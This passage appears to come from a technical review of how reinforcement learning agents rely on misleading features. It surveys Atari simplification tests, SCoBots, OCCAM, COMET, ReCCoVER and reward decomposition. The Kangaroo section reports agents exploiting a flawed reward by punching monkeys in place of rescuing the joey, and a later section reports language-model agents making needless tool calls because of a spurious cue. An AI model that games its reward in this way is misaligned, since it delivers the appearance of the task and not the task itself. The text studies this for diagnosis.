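To check this, the researchers paid at least 128 people to play online. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played a changed version for 15 minutes. This part of the study covered 15 games, with one change each. The researchers compared people with agents using the change in score relative to random play:

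change = [(new score − new random score) − (old score − old random score)] / |old score − old random score|

In Pong, random play scores −20.6 against either opponent. PPO's margin over random play fell by 85%, from 38.6 points to 5.6. People's margin rose by 55%, from 5.4 points to 8.4, although they still lost badly.

People improved in 13 of the 15 games. Their scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it altered the maze. IMPALA was the most robust of the agents that read the screen, yet it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. These are some of the results:

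| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite: ice floes line up and stay still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Boxing: the player's figure is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Space Invaders: shields shift by 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
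| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

The comparison is tilted in people's favor. The researchers picked these 15 changes because most agents did badly on them and they expected people to cope, so the results can't show how often agents fail when a game gets simpler. Some agents benefited from other changes. For instance, DQN's score in Star Gunner rose from 59,269 to 235,031 when the flying enemies stayed still.

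People also always played the changed version last and could keep learning as they played, so part of their improvement may be practice. In most games, they started from a much lower level than the agents. The lazy opponent reduced PPO to roughly the score that people had reached in normal Pong. The study is good evidence that people adapt to these changes better than the agents, but the agents often still scored as high as a beginner.

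### What a drop in score proves

If an agent's score collapses after a change, its success depended on something the change removed or altered. The researchers go further and conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts and choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. Their results for Pong support this well, but some of the other score drops have different explanations.

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. But punching monkeys earns more points than climbing, as Delfosse and colleagues point out, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. The simplified version has no monkeys, which removes the agents' main source of points. They scored zero there, which shows that they never learned a dependable way up to the joey, but not that they mistook one feature for another. Going after monkeys was a good way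 to earn the reward they had trained on. The fault lay in that reward, and when Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey, their own agents completed the level.

In Boxing, an agent might recognise its own boxer by its shade and then use the boxer's position exactly as a good player would. Turning the figure red would make this agent fail because it could no longer find its boxer. The drop in score shows that the agent needs the original shade, but not that it bases its tactics on the wrong feature.

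In Freeway, a road-crossing game, what an agent appears to rely on can depend heavily on how the game is changed. When all the cars stood still, PPO's score fell to 8 and IMPALA's rose to 35. In another version, which stopped the cars at the edge, PPO scored 39 and IMPALA only 11. The first version alone would suggest that PPO depends on moving traffic and IMPALA doesn't, while the second would suggest the opposite.

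A steady score after a feature changes is also limited evidence that agents of that type don't depend on the feature. One set of DQN agents did slightly better in Breakout when all the bricks were red, scoring 144 instead of 123, but another set failed almost completely after a similar change.

### Attention during training

Those agents come from *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which tracked saliency throughout training. The paper defines an agent's "attention" to an object as the share of total saliency that falls on the object's pixels. The researchers trained 10 Breakout agents with each of four algorithms. By the end of training, agents trained with DQN and a variant called QR-DQN gave about 60% of their attention to the bricks, compared with about 20% for PPO and another algorithm, A2C. Despite this difference, QR-DQN, PPO and A2C all reached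 scores of about 400.

The researchers then recoloured the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the PPO and A2C agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which none of the agents attended to much, did not measurably affect any agent. In this case, the saliency measurements showed which agents were vulnerable. But the DQN agent in the other study coped with red bricks, so the result may apply only to these networks and colours.

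In one task from the same study, the agent has two ways of finding its target. The agent controls a simulated human arm with 26 muscles, in front of a screen and four coloured buttons. The screen shows a colour, and the agent has four seconds to press the matching button. It receives an image of the scene and proprioception, which is information about the position of its joints and the forces on them.

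The trained agents gave more attention to proprioception than to vision. The buttons never moved, so an agent could learn which arm position reached each one and needed vision only to see the screen.

To test whether this was due to the fixed layout, the researchers trained new agents while randomly shifting the buttons by 10 centimetres. After 50 million steps, these agents gave significantly more attention to the buttons than the original agents did (p = 0.009). They also performed far worse, averaging −4.5 compared with the original agents' 76.4. The researchers attribute the lower scores to the task being harder, and suggest that the original agents had overfitted to a redundant source of information.

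By the optimality standard, however, the original agents were right to rely on body position to press the buttons, because looking at a button that never moves gives an agent no new information. Body position would become the wrong feature only if someone moved a button. The original agents would then probably reach for the old place, though the researchers didn't test this. The experiment shows that varied training changes what agents attend to, and that attending to the right object doesn't guarantee a good score.

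### Concepts that a person can remove

Moving the buttons is a way to repair a shortcut by making it useless during training. Delfosse and colleagues instead remove the misleading feature from the agent's input. Their readable agents, called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), make a decision in three steps:

1. An object detector turns the screen into a list of objects with properties such as position, size and colour.
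2. A fixed set of functions calculates relations, such as an object's speed or the distance between two objects.
3. A decision tree chooses an action from these properties and relations. The researchers first train a small neural network to do this, because networks are easier to train, and then convert it into a tree.

Anyone who finds an unsuitable concept in the tree can delete it and train the agent without it. The original Pong agents had come to depend on the opponent's position. The researchers deleted the opponent from the concepts and trained new agents, which averaged 17.5 points in normal Pong, compared with 17.2 for agents that could use the opponent's position. The new agents also played well when the opponent was hidden. They won by returning steep shots that the opponent struggled to reach.

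Deleting a feature from a policy's input guarantees that the policy can't use it, but a person has to notice the problem first. Readability alone didn't prevent the shortcut, since the first SCoBots relied on the opponent's paddle as the ordinary agents did. People can also delete too much. In Boxing, SCoBots averaged 97.1 points with the full set of concepts and 69.0 after the researchers removed those they considered unimportant.

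SCoBots also need a reliable list of objects. The researchers took theirs from the game's memory, which an agent relying on a camera in the real world wouldn't have. To imitate a less reliable detector, they hid 5% of the objects and added errors of about 3 pixels to the positions. Only the scores in Kangaroo dropped noticeably, but this test used the neural networks, not the decision trees. The method also can't yet describe the layout of a maze, which matters in games such as Ms. Pac-Man.

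Training took 7.6 hours on average with the reduced set of concepts, compared with 10.8 hours for agents that read the screen. With the full set it took 12.5 hours, and over 25 hours in Seaquest, because the number of relations grows quickly with the number of objects. In the study of simplified games, performance dropped least overall for SCoBots, by about 20%, but it still dropped by 30% or more in 6 of the 15 games.

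### Masking everything except the objects

Blüml and colleagues tried a fix that doesn't require identifying the misleading feature. Their method, OCCAM (Object-Centric Attention via Masking), blacks out everything on the screen except the objects and gives the result to an ordinary neural network. They compared several ways of showing the objects with each other and with a plain list of object positions and properties. They trained all the agents with PPO on normal Pong.

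| What the agent receives | Normal Pong | Lazy opponent | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| full screen in grey | 21 | −4.4 | not reported |
| objects as they appear | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| objects as white rectangles | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| rectangles shaded by type of object | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| a separate image for each type of object | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| list of objects | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

The masks' success is surprising because the masked images still show the opponent's paddle, so the agents could have used the shortcut but mostly didn't. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the type of network matters. It processes neighbouring pixels together, and the ball touches the agent's own paddle while the opponent stays on the far side. With the background gone, the network may learn more easily from the ball. A list of objects has no such layout, which would fit the collapse in the last row. This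 explanation is plausible, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. With white rectangles, the 95% confidence interval for the score against the lazy opponent runs from −2 to 20. When *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* repeated the test with objects shown as they appear in the game, the agents scored 12 instead of 20. In other games, the masks protected agents well against colour changes but much less against changes in how objects behave, such as different traffic in Freeway.

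Masking can even create a new weakness by hiding a feature that the agent needs. In River Raid, the player flies a jet along a river and has to avoid the banks, but the mask removes the river because it is part of the background. Agents that saw only the objects still scored 7,939, slightly more than the 7,849 of agents that saw the full screen, because they could learn the river's course by playing. When the researchers straightened the river, the agents with only the objects scored 2,904, while those with the full screen scored 6,689.

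Most of the masks add little to training time, which was 2 to 4 hours per agent with or without them. Using a separate image for each type of object increased it to 6 to 10 hours. Like SCoBots, the masked agents got their information about objects from software that reads the game's memory, so the masks might help less with a less accurate detector.

### Learning what causes what

A third approach is to work out the rules that govern the game, so that an agent can distinguish the ball's movement from things that merely happen alongside it. Dillies and colleagues call such a set of rules a causal world model, and their program COMET (Causal Object-centric Model Extraction Tool) tries to find one automatically.

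COMET records the screen and the game's internal memory during play, then searches for simple equations that link the two. In one example, the ball's height equals the number in a certain memory cell minus 14. COMET then looks for an equation that predicts how this number changes from one moment to the next, and finds that the game adds the number in a second cell, which holds the ball's vertical speed. It continues until it has an equation for every cell that matters. A language model then labels the cells with their meanings.

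Dillies and colleagues report COMET's results for Pong and Freeway, each from a single game of about 8,000 steps played by a person. Most of the equations were correct, and the researchers checked some of them by changing the memory and watching the screen. But in Pong, COMET made the same mistake as the agents it was meant to help. Its equation has the ball's speed directly setting the speed of the opponent's paddle, because the two nearly always match. The opponent actually moves up or down depending on where the ball is, but that rule is more complicated, and the search favors simple equations. The researchers propose having COMET change the ball's speed and check whether the opponent's movement changes immediately, but they had not yet built this.

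COMET also needs access to the program's internal memory, which is available for a simulated game but not for a real road. Dillies and colleagues didn't train an agent with the extracted models, so there is no score to compare with those of SCoBots or OCCAM.

Even a perfect model of Pong might not prevent the shortcut. The opponent follows the ball in the real game, so it would also do so in an accurate model, and an agent that practised there would meet the same correlation. The model would be more useful for generating games in which the opponent moves independently of the ball, so that the agent could no longer use the opponent's position to find the ball.

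## Can the right features change from one situation to the next?

An agent may need to use a feature in one situation and ignore it in another. Gajcin and Dusparic take an example from Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in which a system decides which patients need urgent care. Heart attacks often cause arm pain, so the system learns to call for emergency treatment when a patient's arm hurts, even if the patient has only a minor arm injury. Arm pain should help determine the treatment for an injured arm, but it should make no difference to the treatment for a heart attack, where it is a side effect. Removing arm pain from the input would stop the false alarms, but the system would then lack information it needs to treat injured arms.

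### One fixed set of causes

Relying on arm pain when the heart attack is the true reason for treatment is an example of causal confusion. Agents that learn by copying an expert are prone to it. De Haan and colleagues showed this with the dashboard indicator that lights up when a driver brakes. Their remedy assumes that one unknown set of features causes the expert's actions and that the remaining features never do.

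With n features, the method searches 2ⁿ candidate sets for the right one. A single network learns a policy for every set. At each training step, the researchers pick a set at random, replace every other feature with zero and give the network a list of the features they kept. They then use interventions to choose among the sets. In one version, they ask the expert what to do in states where the candidate policies disagree most. In another, they let the policies act and look for the features that go with high rewards.

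*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) objects that the number of candidates grows exponentially, and that the researchers tested the method in simplified environments after adding the misleading feature themselves. But causal confusion also occurs without such additions. De Haan and colleagues cite driving experiments in a near-photorealistic video game, where networks given the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than networks without it. When the networks drove the car, those given its path averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the others.

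A fixed set of features can leave out the dashboard indicator, because it is never a reason to brake. A fixed set works less well for the car's own speed. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes an "inertia problem", in which a driving policy that receives the car's speed as an input learns that a stopped car stays stopped. Removing speed everywhere would fix this problem, but a driver needs to know the car's speed on the open road. According to the same paper, each kind of causal confusion in copying agents has so far needed its own fix or has required asking an expert during training, which is expensive. Some recent work still looks for a single set of causes. For example, *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) represents a robot's policy with one causal graph over the parts of its observation.

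In agents that learn from reward, Lyle and colleagues found that many algorithms lead to causal confusion if the agent explores too little.

### The right features for a region of states

To say which features are right in a particular situation, we need a definition that can give different answers for different states. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, offer one that fits the optimality standard. Divide the features into a set X and the rest, Y. Then Y is *policy irrelevant* in state s if there is an action a for which

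Q*(s′, a) ≥ Q*(s′, a′), for every action a′ and every state s′ that matches s on X

Q* is the Q-value of an action for an agent that acts optimally from then on. The condition means that the same action is best however the features in Y vary, so X is enough to determine what to do. We can define a correct feature set for a region as a smallest set X that is enough in every state of the region.

Suppose that running a red light or hitting the car ahead costs 10 points and waiting costs 1.

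| Light | Car ahead | Best action | Smallest set that determines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | moving | wait | light |
| red | stopped | wait | light, or car ahead |
| green | moving | go | light and car ahead |
| green | stopped | wait | car ahead |

Behind a stopped car at a red light, either the light or the car is reason enough to wait. But only the light is reason enough in both red-light states, with or without a stopped car, so the correct set of features for the red-light region is the light alone. For the green-light region, the correct set is both features. The light belongs in the set even where its colour never varies, because the agent has to look at it to know which region it is in.

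Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (1996), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, give a general definition of this pattern, in which a variable matters in one context but not in another. In its simplest form, variables A and Y are independent in a context c if

P(A | Y, c) = P(A | c)

for every value of Y that can occur in that context. Let A be the best action and Y the movement of the car ahead. At a red light, the probability that waiting is best is 1 whether the car is moving or stopped, so the equation holds. At a green light, the probability that going is best is 1 if the car is moving and 0 if it has stopped, so the equation fails.

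Ordinary independence would require the equation to hold for both colours, so an ordinary diagram has to keep the arrow from the car ahead to the best action. The graph test described earlier therefore treats the car as a requisite observation for the whole junction. The idea that independence can depend on context first appeared in research on influence diagrams, according to *Exploiting Contextual Independence In Probabilistic Inference* (2011).

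Boutilier and colleagues detect this kind of independence by writing the rule as a tree. At the junction, the tree branches first on the light. If the light is red, the answer is to wait. If it is green, the tree branches on the car ahead, and the answer is to go only if that car is moving. Nothing under the "red" branch depends on the car, so in that context we can delete the car's arrow and apply d-separation to the remaining graph.

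Any variable the tree test marks as irrelevant is irrelevant, but the test can miss others. For example, if the car ahead has stopped, waiting is best whatever the light shows. This tree checks the light first, so the test doesn't mark the light as irrelevant in that situation. It would if the tree checked the car first.

We can ask the same question about an agent's own policy. If its action at a red light depends on the car ahead but the best action doesn't, the agent is relying on the wrong feature in that context, even if it uses the car ahead correctly elsewhere.

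### How ReCCoVER looks for the error

Gajcin and Dusparic designed their method, ReCCoVER, to find errors of this kind before anyone puts an agent to use. It has five steps:

1. **Find the critical states.** Checking every state would take too long, so ReCCoVER looks for states whose value V is higher than that of any state the agent can reach in one step. The agent is often about to collect a reward there, for instance by crossing the junction correctly.
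2. **Train one policy on many feature sets.** This step adapts the network of de Haan and colleagues to learn from reward. In each training episode, the network sees only a randomly chosen set of features, together with a list of which ones they are.
3. **Create unfamiliar versions of each critical state.** ReCCoVER forces one feature at a time to a different value. It gives each resulting state a novelty score of 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited it, or 1 if the agent never has. In the tests, the score had to exceed 0.9. Two visits already reduce it to 0.71, so only states that the agent had visited once or never qualified.
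4. **Compare returns.** The agent and each of the restricted policies start from the altered state and act for a few steps. If the agent does much worse than a policy that lacks some feature, ReCCoVER flags the state. If every policy fails, the change may simply have made the task impossible, perhaps by putting the goal out of reach.
5. **Propose a different set.** A person examines the flagged cases, marks out the region where the agent's error does harm, and proposes that the agent use the successful policy's features there.

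The fourth step distinguishes an agent that relied on the wrong feature from one that faced a hard problem, which a drop in score alone can't do. A policy that never saw what the car ahead did can't have learned to copy it. If that policy succeeds where the agent fails, the agent's reliance on the car ahead is a likely explanation.

### Results in two small worlds

One test uses a taxi that moves around a 5×5 grid, collects a passenger and drives to a destination. The agent sees its two coordinates, the passenger's location, the destination and an extra "passenger descriptor" that usually predicts the destination. The other test uses the six-feature traffic world described earlier.

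Gajcin and Dusparic deliberately trained a confused agent for each world. In the taxi, they randomised the destination the agent saw, so it had to rely on the descriptor. In the traffic world, they randomised the light's colour, so the agent had to follow the car ahead. After applying ReCCoVER, they trained a new agent with the proposed features and tested it in the same way.

| Agent | Critical states | Altered versions per critical state | States flagged |
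|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, confused | 16 | 8.81 | 4 |
| Taxi, retrained | 16 | 8.43 | 0 |
| Traffic, confused | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| Traffic, retrained | 1 | 15 | 0 |

ReCCoVER flagged four taxi states, the drop-offs at the four possible destinations. When the researchers changed the destination but not the descriptor, the confused agent did badly, while a policy without the descriptor did well. ReCCoVER flagged none of the states where the taxi was about to pick up its passenger, because the destination doesn't matter at that point. The researchers therefore had the new agent use the destination and ignore the descriptor only once the passenger was on board.

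In the traffic world, the critical states were at the light and one step before the goal. ReCCoVER flagged the state at the light after an intervention created a red light that the car ahead was driving through. The confused agent followed that car and ran the light. A policy that received the light as input, but not the other car's action, stopped.

### Why the red-light set fails for the whole drive

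The policy that stopped at the red light would be a bad choice for the whole trip. Like the light policy in the simplified traffic world, it may drive into the car ahead if that car stops at a green light. A policy that can't see the light's colour correctly waits behind the stopped car, but it also follows a car that runs a red light. Gajcin and Dusparic therefore trained the new agent to ignore the other car's action at a red light and to use it everywhere else.

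An agent that uses all six features throughout can act correctly in both situations, but having the features doesn't ensure that it uses them correctly. In ordinary traffic, it could still learn to follow the car ahead at red lights. Specifying a set of features for each region excludes this mistake. A search for one fixed set can't exclude it, because each of the two features is necessary somewhere and the search would have to keep both.

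Of the two tests, only the traffic world shows a need for different feature sets in different situations. In the taxi test, the agent can always ignore the descriptor, so a fixed set of the original four features would have been enough for the whole task.

### Limits of the tests

The researchers deliberately created an extreme form of the confusion. An agent that has only seen random light colours effectively ignores the light. ReCCoVER can evidently detect this, but an agent that trains normally might rely partly on the light and partly on the car, and produce a smaller difference in returns. The tests don't show whether ReCCoVER would detect that case.

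The researchers also tested only a few feature sets, and the right one was among them. Five features form 32 sets and six form 64, but the restricted policies covered only four sets in the taxi world and three in the traffic world. The researchers chose sets that would let a policy learn at least part of the task. In a task they understood less well, they might have left out the right set. They also identified the harmful regions by hand, which is easy when the only flagged state is at a traffic light but would be much harder with thousands of states.

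The evidence that retraining worked is weaker in the traffic world than in the taxi world. Gajcin and Dusparic retrained the agent in a changed traffic world where the car ahead sometimes ran red lights. An agent that followed that car would lose points, so ordinary training there might have removed the confusion without any advice from ReCCoVER. They didn't train an agent that way for comparison. The number of critical states also fell from two to one after retraining, and they don't say which one remained. If it was the state just before the goal, finding no confusion there doesn't show whether retraining fixed the problem at red lights.

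ReCCoVER chooses critical states by their value, so it can also skip states where the right action matters a great deal. It would skip the moment a pedestrian steps onto an open road, because the agent isn't about to collect a reward and its prospects improve once the pedestrian has crossed. It would miss mistakes with delayed consequences too, because the policies acted for only three steps in the taxi world and one in the traffic world.

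Gajcin and Dusparic describe their work as exploratory and list most of its manual steps as things to automate. The work is best read as a demonstration that the procedure can work when someone already knows roughly what is wrong.

### How an average hides the error

Attribution can score every feature in many states at once, so it seems to be a quicker check. But researchers often average the scores across states, which can make a dangerous agent look the same as a safe one.

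Suppose an inspector tests three drivers at 100 moments. A feature's influence at each moment is 1 if changing it alone would change the driver's action, and 0 otherwise. The *careful driver* follows the car ahead on the open road and obeys the light at the junction. The *follower* always follows the car ahead. The *early braker* reacts to distant lights, but follows the car ahead after reaching them.

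| Driver | 80 moments with no light in view | 10 moments with a light far ahead | 10 moments at a red light that the car ahead runs | Average influence of light | Average influence of car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful driver | car | car | light | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Follower | car | car | car | 0 | 1 |
| Early braker | car | light | car | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The early braker runs all ten red lights, yet its averages are identical to the careful driver's. The follower's averages differ from the careful driver's by only 0.1, and the car ahead is the most important feature for all three drivers. The inspector can see the error only by looking at the red-light moments separately.

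Real summaries also combine situations in this way. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* averages an agent's attention to each object over 50 inputs, each of which must contain all the objects under study. The averages are useful for comparing agents or following one through training, but they can't show whether an agent attended to an object at the wrong moment.

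*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *aggregation bias* for the information lost when a feature's differing effects are averaged. In a model that predicts bicycle rentals, for example, the hour of the day has a different effect on working days than on other days, and a single average curve shows neither pattern accurately. The paper's method, GADGET, repeatedly splits the data into regions so that each feature's effect varies as little as possible within a region. It might split the rental data into working days and other days.

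*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses a similar measure of how much effects vary. At each value of a feature, it takes the average squared difference between the individual effects and their mean:

H = average of (h − μ)²

It then averages H over the feature's values and takes the square root, which gives the typical difference between an individual effect and the average. If we apply the same idea to the influence of the car ahead, the typical difference for the careful driver is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. If we separate the junction from the rest of the road, the typical difference falls to zero in both parts.

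The driver who follows the car ahead relies on it everywhere, so a method that splits data where effects vary would find nothing to split. Such a method can discover where an agent changes the features it uses, but not where the agent should have changed them and didn't. Finding those places requires a separate account of which features are correct in each region.

Another way to avoid averaging is to report separate scores for each state. Wang, Meng and colleagues do this in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) for an agent that waters crops. One day's decision might get scores of 0.8 for humidity and 0.1 each for crop weight and sunlight. To score a feature, they change it slightly, let the change affect other features as it would in the world, and measure how much the action changes. Humidity, for instance, affects the amount of water both directly and through crop weight.

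The method requires a diagram of which variables affect which. Like Shapley values based on correlation, it can credit the light for the follower's action, because turning the light red usually stops the car ahead.

### Finding the regions automatically

Long before ReCCoVER, Dietterich pointed out in *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that the destination in the taxi world is irrelevant while the taxi is fetching its passenger. A programmer who divides the task into fetching and delivering can therefore let the agent ignore different features in each part. Together with other simplifications, this reduced the number of values the agent had to store from 3,000 to 632.

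Jong and Stone found this boundary without a programmer's help. They trained an agent on the taxi task 25 separate times and compared its estimates of Q. For each state on 20 sample trips, they used a statistical test to check whether a single action could be best for every possible destination. A program then summarised the results as rules, including one that the destination is relevant only when the passenger is in the taxi. Gajcin and Dusparic later identified the same region by hand.

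Some of the other rules were wrong. Under one, the taxi's vertical position didn't matter if it was carrying a passenger in the rightmost column, where going left is usually best. This was wrong because one possible destination is in the top right corner. Jong and Stone limited the effect of such errors by letting the agent choose when to apply each rule. On larger maps with new obstacles, agents with the rules learned the task much faster than agents without them.

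They also explain why hiding an irrelevant feature during training can backfire. An agent may not need a feature to choose its next action, but may need it to tell how valuable its current state is. If it can't tell, it may choose worse states to move into. ReCCoVER's retraining step, which randomises features in part of the world, could have the same problem.

The method of Jong and Stone relies on learning a small task many times over, and it shows what a good policy needs without examining what a suspect agent uses. Later methods automate other parts of the problem:

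- Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, infer which objects affect one another in a particular part of the state space. They use this to generate additional training data, but it doesn't reveal which features a policy should read.
- *Context-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2025) trains a network to multiply each input about the racing conditions by a number between 0 and 1, so that the agent can ignore the input when it is irrelevant. The network learns from reward, so if a misleading input earned as much as the right one in training, nothing would stop the network from keeping it.
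- *GABRIL* (2025) guides copying agents towards the right inputs with recordings of where people looked. Gaze shifts with the situation, but it is an imperfect guide to what people use.

None of these methods takes a trained agent, finds the region where it relies on the wrong feature, and proposes a better set of features for that region. *Seeing is not Believing* (2023) notes that finding misleading correlations usually requires knowledge of the subject, and that some methods need a person to inspect explanations of the model.

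A language model can sometimes take over this judgement. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 500 factual questions, which typically called for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which typically called for running code. They added an irrelevant line resembling a web-index label to every factual question. As with the taxi's passenger descriptor, relying on this line did no harm in training, because a search was usually appropriate when the line appeared.

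The researchers then put the same line in front of school mathematics problems from a test called GSM8K. The agent searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the line. Its accuracy hardly changed, at 83.0% with the line and 84.4% without it, because an agent can ignore a useless search and still solve the problem. Similar cues for running code had little effect on factual questions. The agent had made little progress on the mathematics task, and the researchers suggest that a cue becomes linked to a tool only after the agent learns to use that tool well.

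The correction used a second language model to judge whether each tool call was necessary for the question, and deducted half a point for each unnecessary one. With the misleading line present, searches on the school problems fell to 0.2%, and accuracy was 92.8%. The judge considers each call in context, so nobody has to mark out regions in advance. But an agent trained this way will learn the judge's mistakes about which tools a question needs, and the judgement was fairly easy in these experiments because a school mathematics problem almost never requires a web search.

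## How do the right features change when several things are optimised together?

An agent often has to balance several goals, or share a road or network with other agents whose results depend on its actions. Joint optimisation means choosing actions to maximise a total of these goals or results. Adding another goal or result to the total can change which features the agent should rely on, even if its inputs and surroundings stay the same.

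### Adding a goal

At the junction where the car ahead matches the light 95% of the time, an agent loses points only for running red lights and for waiting. If it can see the light, it gains nothing from also seeing the car ahead. Now suppose it also loses 10 points for hitting a stopped car. The table gives the average number of points the best policy loses per moment with each set of inputs.

| The agent sees | Red-light fine only | Fine and collision penalty |
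|---|---|---|
| light and car ahead | 0.5 | 0.525 |
| light only | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| car ahead only | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| neither | 1 | 1 |

When both penalties apply, hiding the car ahead raises the loss by 0.225, the same amount as hiding the light. The light policy, which was the best possible before, now does no better than the car policy.

The collision penalty makes the car ahead requisite, but a penalty smaller than the 1 point lost by waiting would not change the best policy. Adding a goal that the agent can't affect, such as a fixed toll for using the road, would not change which features are right to rely on.

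### Changing the weights

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, trained agents to tilt the antennas of a simulated mobile network. At each step, an agent can tilt its antenna up by one degree, tilt it down by one degree or leave it alone. The reward combines coverage (whether the signal is strong enough) with quality (whether it is clear enough of interference and noise):

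reward = 0.6 × [signal strength above −110 dBm] + 0.4 × [signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio above 13 dB]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. For one user and one step, there are four possible results:

| Coverage | Quality | Reward with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Reward with the weights swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| no | yes | 0.4 | 0.6 |
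| no | no | 0 | 0 |

With the original weights, any tilt that provides coverage beats any tilt that doesn't, and quality matters only when tilts tie on coverage. If the weights are swapped, quality comes first and coverage only breaks ties. An agent that ignored quality whenever the tilts differed in coverage would therefore be right with the original weights and wrong with the swapped ones. The original ranking holds for any weights that give coverage more than half of the total.

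The weights do matter when many users share the antennas, as in the simulation, which has 10,000 users and seven base stations. Suppose the reward adds up over users, and tilting an antenna up would bring coverage to 100 people but reduce quality for others. With the original weights, the tilt is worthwhile if fewer than 150 people lose good quality, since 100 × 0.6 = 150 × 0.4. With the weights swapped, the limit is about 67. The agent therefore needs to consider both coverage and quality, and the weights determine how it should trade them off. Terra and colleagues did not train agents with other weights, so these figures describe what an agent should do under each reward, not what their agents did.

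### Three goals in one video stream

A reward with several goals can make an agent's previous action one of the right inputs to rely on. In other cases the previous action can be misleading, as it was for the agents that de Haan and colleagues trained to copy Pong players.

Dethise, Canini and Kandula (2019), in *Cracking Open the Black Box*, studied Pensieve, an agent that controls the quality of online video. The video arrives in 4-second chunks. Before each chunk, the agent chooses one of six bit rates, from 0.3 to 4.3 megabits per second. A higher rate gives a better picture but takes longer to download, and playback stalls if the buffer of already downloaded video runs out. The reward for each chunk is

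reward = bit rate − 4.3 × (seconds stalled) − (size of the change in bit rate)

Pensieve has 25 inputs. To find out which it uses, the researchers applied LIME, a method that fits a simple linear formula to an agent's behaviour around a single decision. On average over 6,816 decisions, the previous bit rate received 37.7% of the total weight, the buffer 18.4% and the latest download speed 15.4%. No other input received more than 3%.

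The penalty for changes explains why the previous bit rate should matter so much. Suppose a rate of 1.85 would stall the next chunk for 0.2 seconds and a rate of 0.75 would not stall it at all. Counting only that chunk, the rewards are:

| Previous bit rate | Reward for choosing 1.85 | Reward for choosing 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.85 | 0.99 | −0.35 |
| 0.75 | −0.11 | 0.75 |

The agent should keep whichever rate it had before. Without the penalty for changes, the rewards would be 0.99 and 0.75 in both rows, so the agent should choose 1.85 each time and could ignore the previous rate.

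Dethise and colleagues also tested LIME's ranking by replacing the 22 lowest-ranked inputs with their average values, and the video quality score barely changed. This is good evidence that Pensieve can perform well with the remaining three inputs, but it doesn't show which goal each input served.

### Attributing each goal separately

*CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) shows why the goal matters. It describes a video-streaming agent that chose medium quality in one situation and high quality in another, although the two had very similar histories. For both options in both situations, LIME listed the same main inputs: recent transmission times, chunk sizes and the buffer. An operator could not tell from these lists why the choices differed.

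Patel and colleagues suspect that other methods based on input features would fail in the same way. That seems too pessimistic, because an inspector could copy the inputs one at a time from one situation into the other and see which ones changed the choice. But the inspector still would not know what the agent stood to gain by choosing differently.

Reward decomposition addresses this by calculating a separate Q-value for each goal, which is the future reward the agent can expect from that goal alone. These add up to the ordinary Q-value:

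Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₖ(s, a)

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues use these separate values to explain why an agent prefers one action to another. They also look for a minimal set of reasons that can explain the preference. In the first situation of the video example, medium quality had the higher total because high quality would have caused more stalling. In the second, stalling was unlikely, so high quality had the higher total because of its better picture.

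Some agents learn the separate values during training. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues added this to actor-critic agents, which learn a policy together with an estimate of its value, to help developers see why training goes wrong. CrystalBox instead takes an agent that is already trained, records how much reward it earns from each goal, and trains a separate network to predict these amounts. This leaves the agent unchanged, but it explains what an action leads to, which is not necessarily why the agent took it. High quality might well have caused stalling in the first situation even if the agent chose medium quality by default.

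Separate Shapley values for each goal can also reveal influences that cancel out in the total. A feature's Shapley value for a sum is the sum of its Shapley values for the parts, so a positive influence on one goal can offset a negative influence on another. For example, an antenna's current angle might raise the expected share of users with coverage by 10 percentage points but lower the share with good quality by 15 points.

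| Weights for coverage and quality | Influence through coverage | Influence through quality | Influence on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | +0.06 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | +0.04 | −0.09 | −0.05 |

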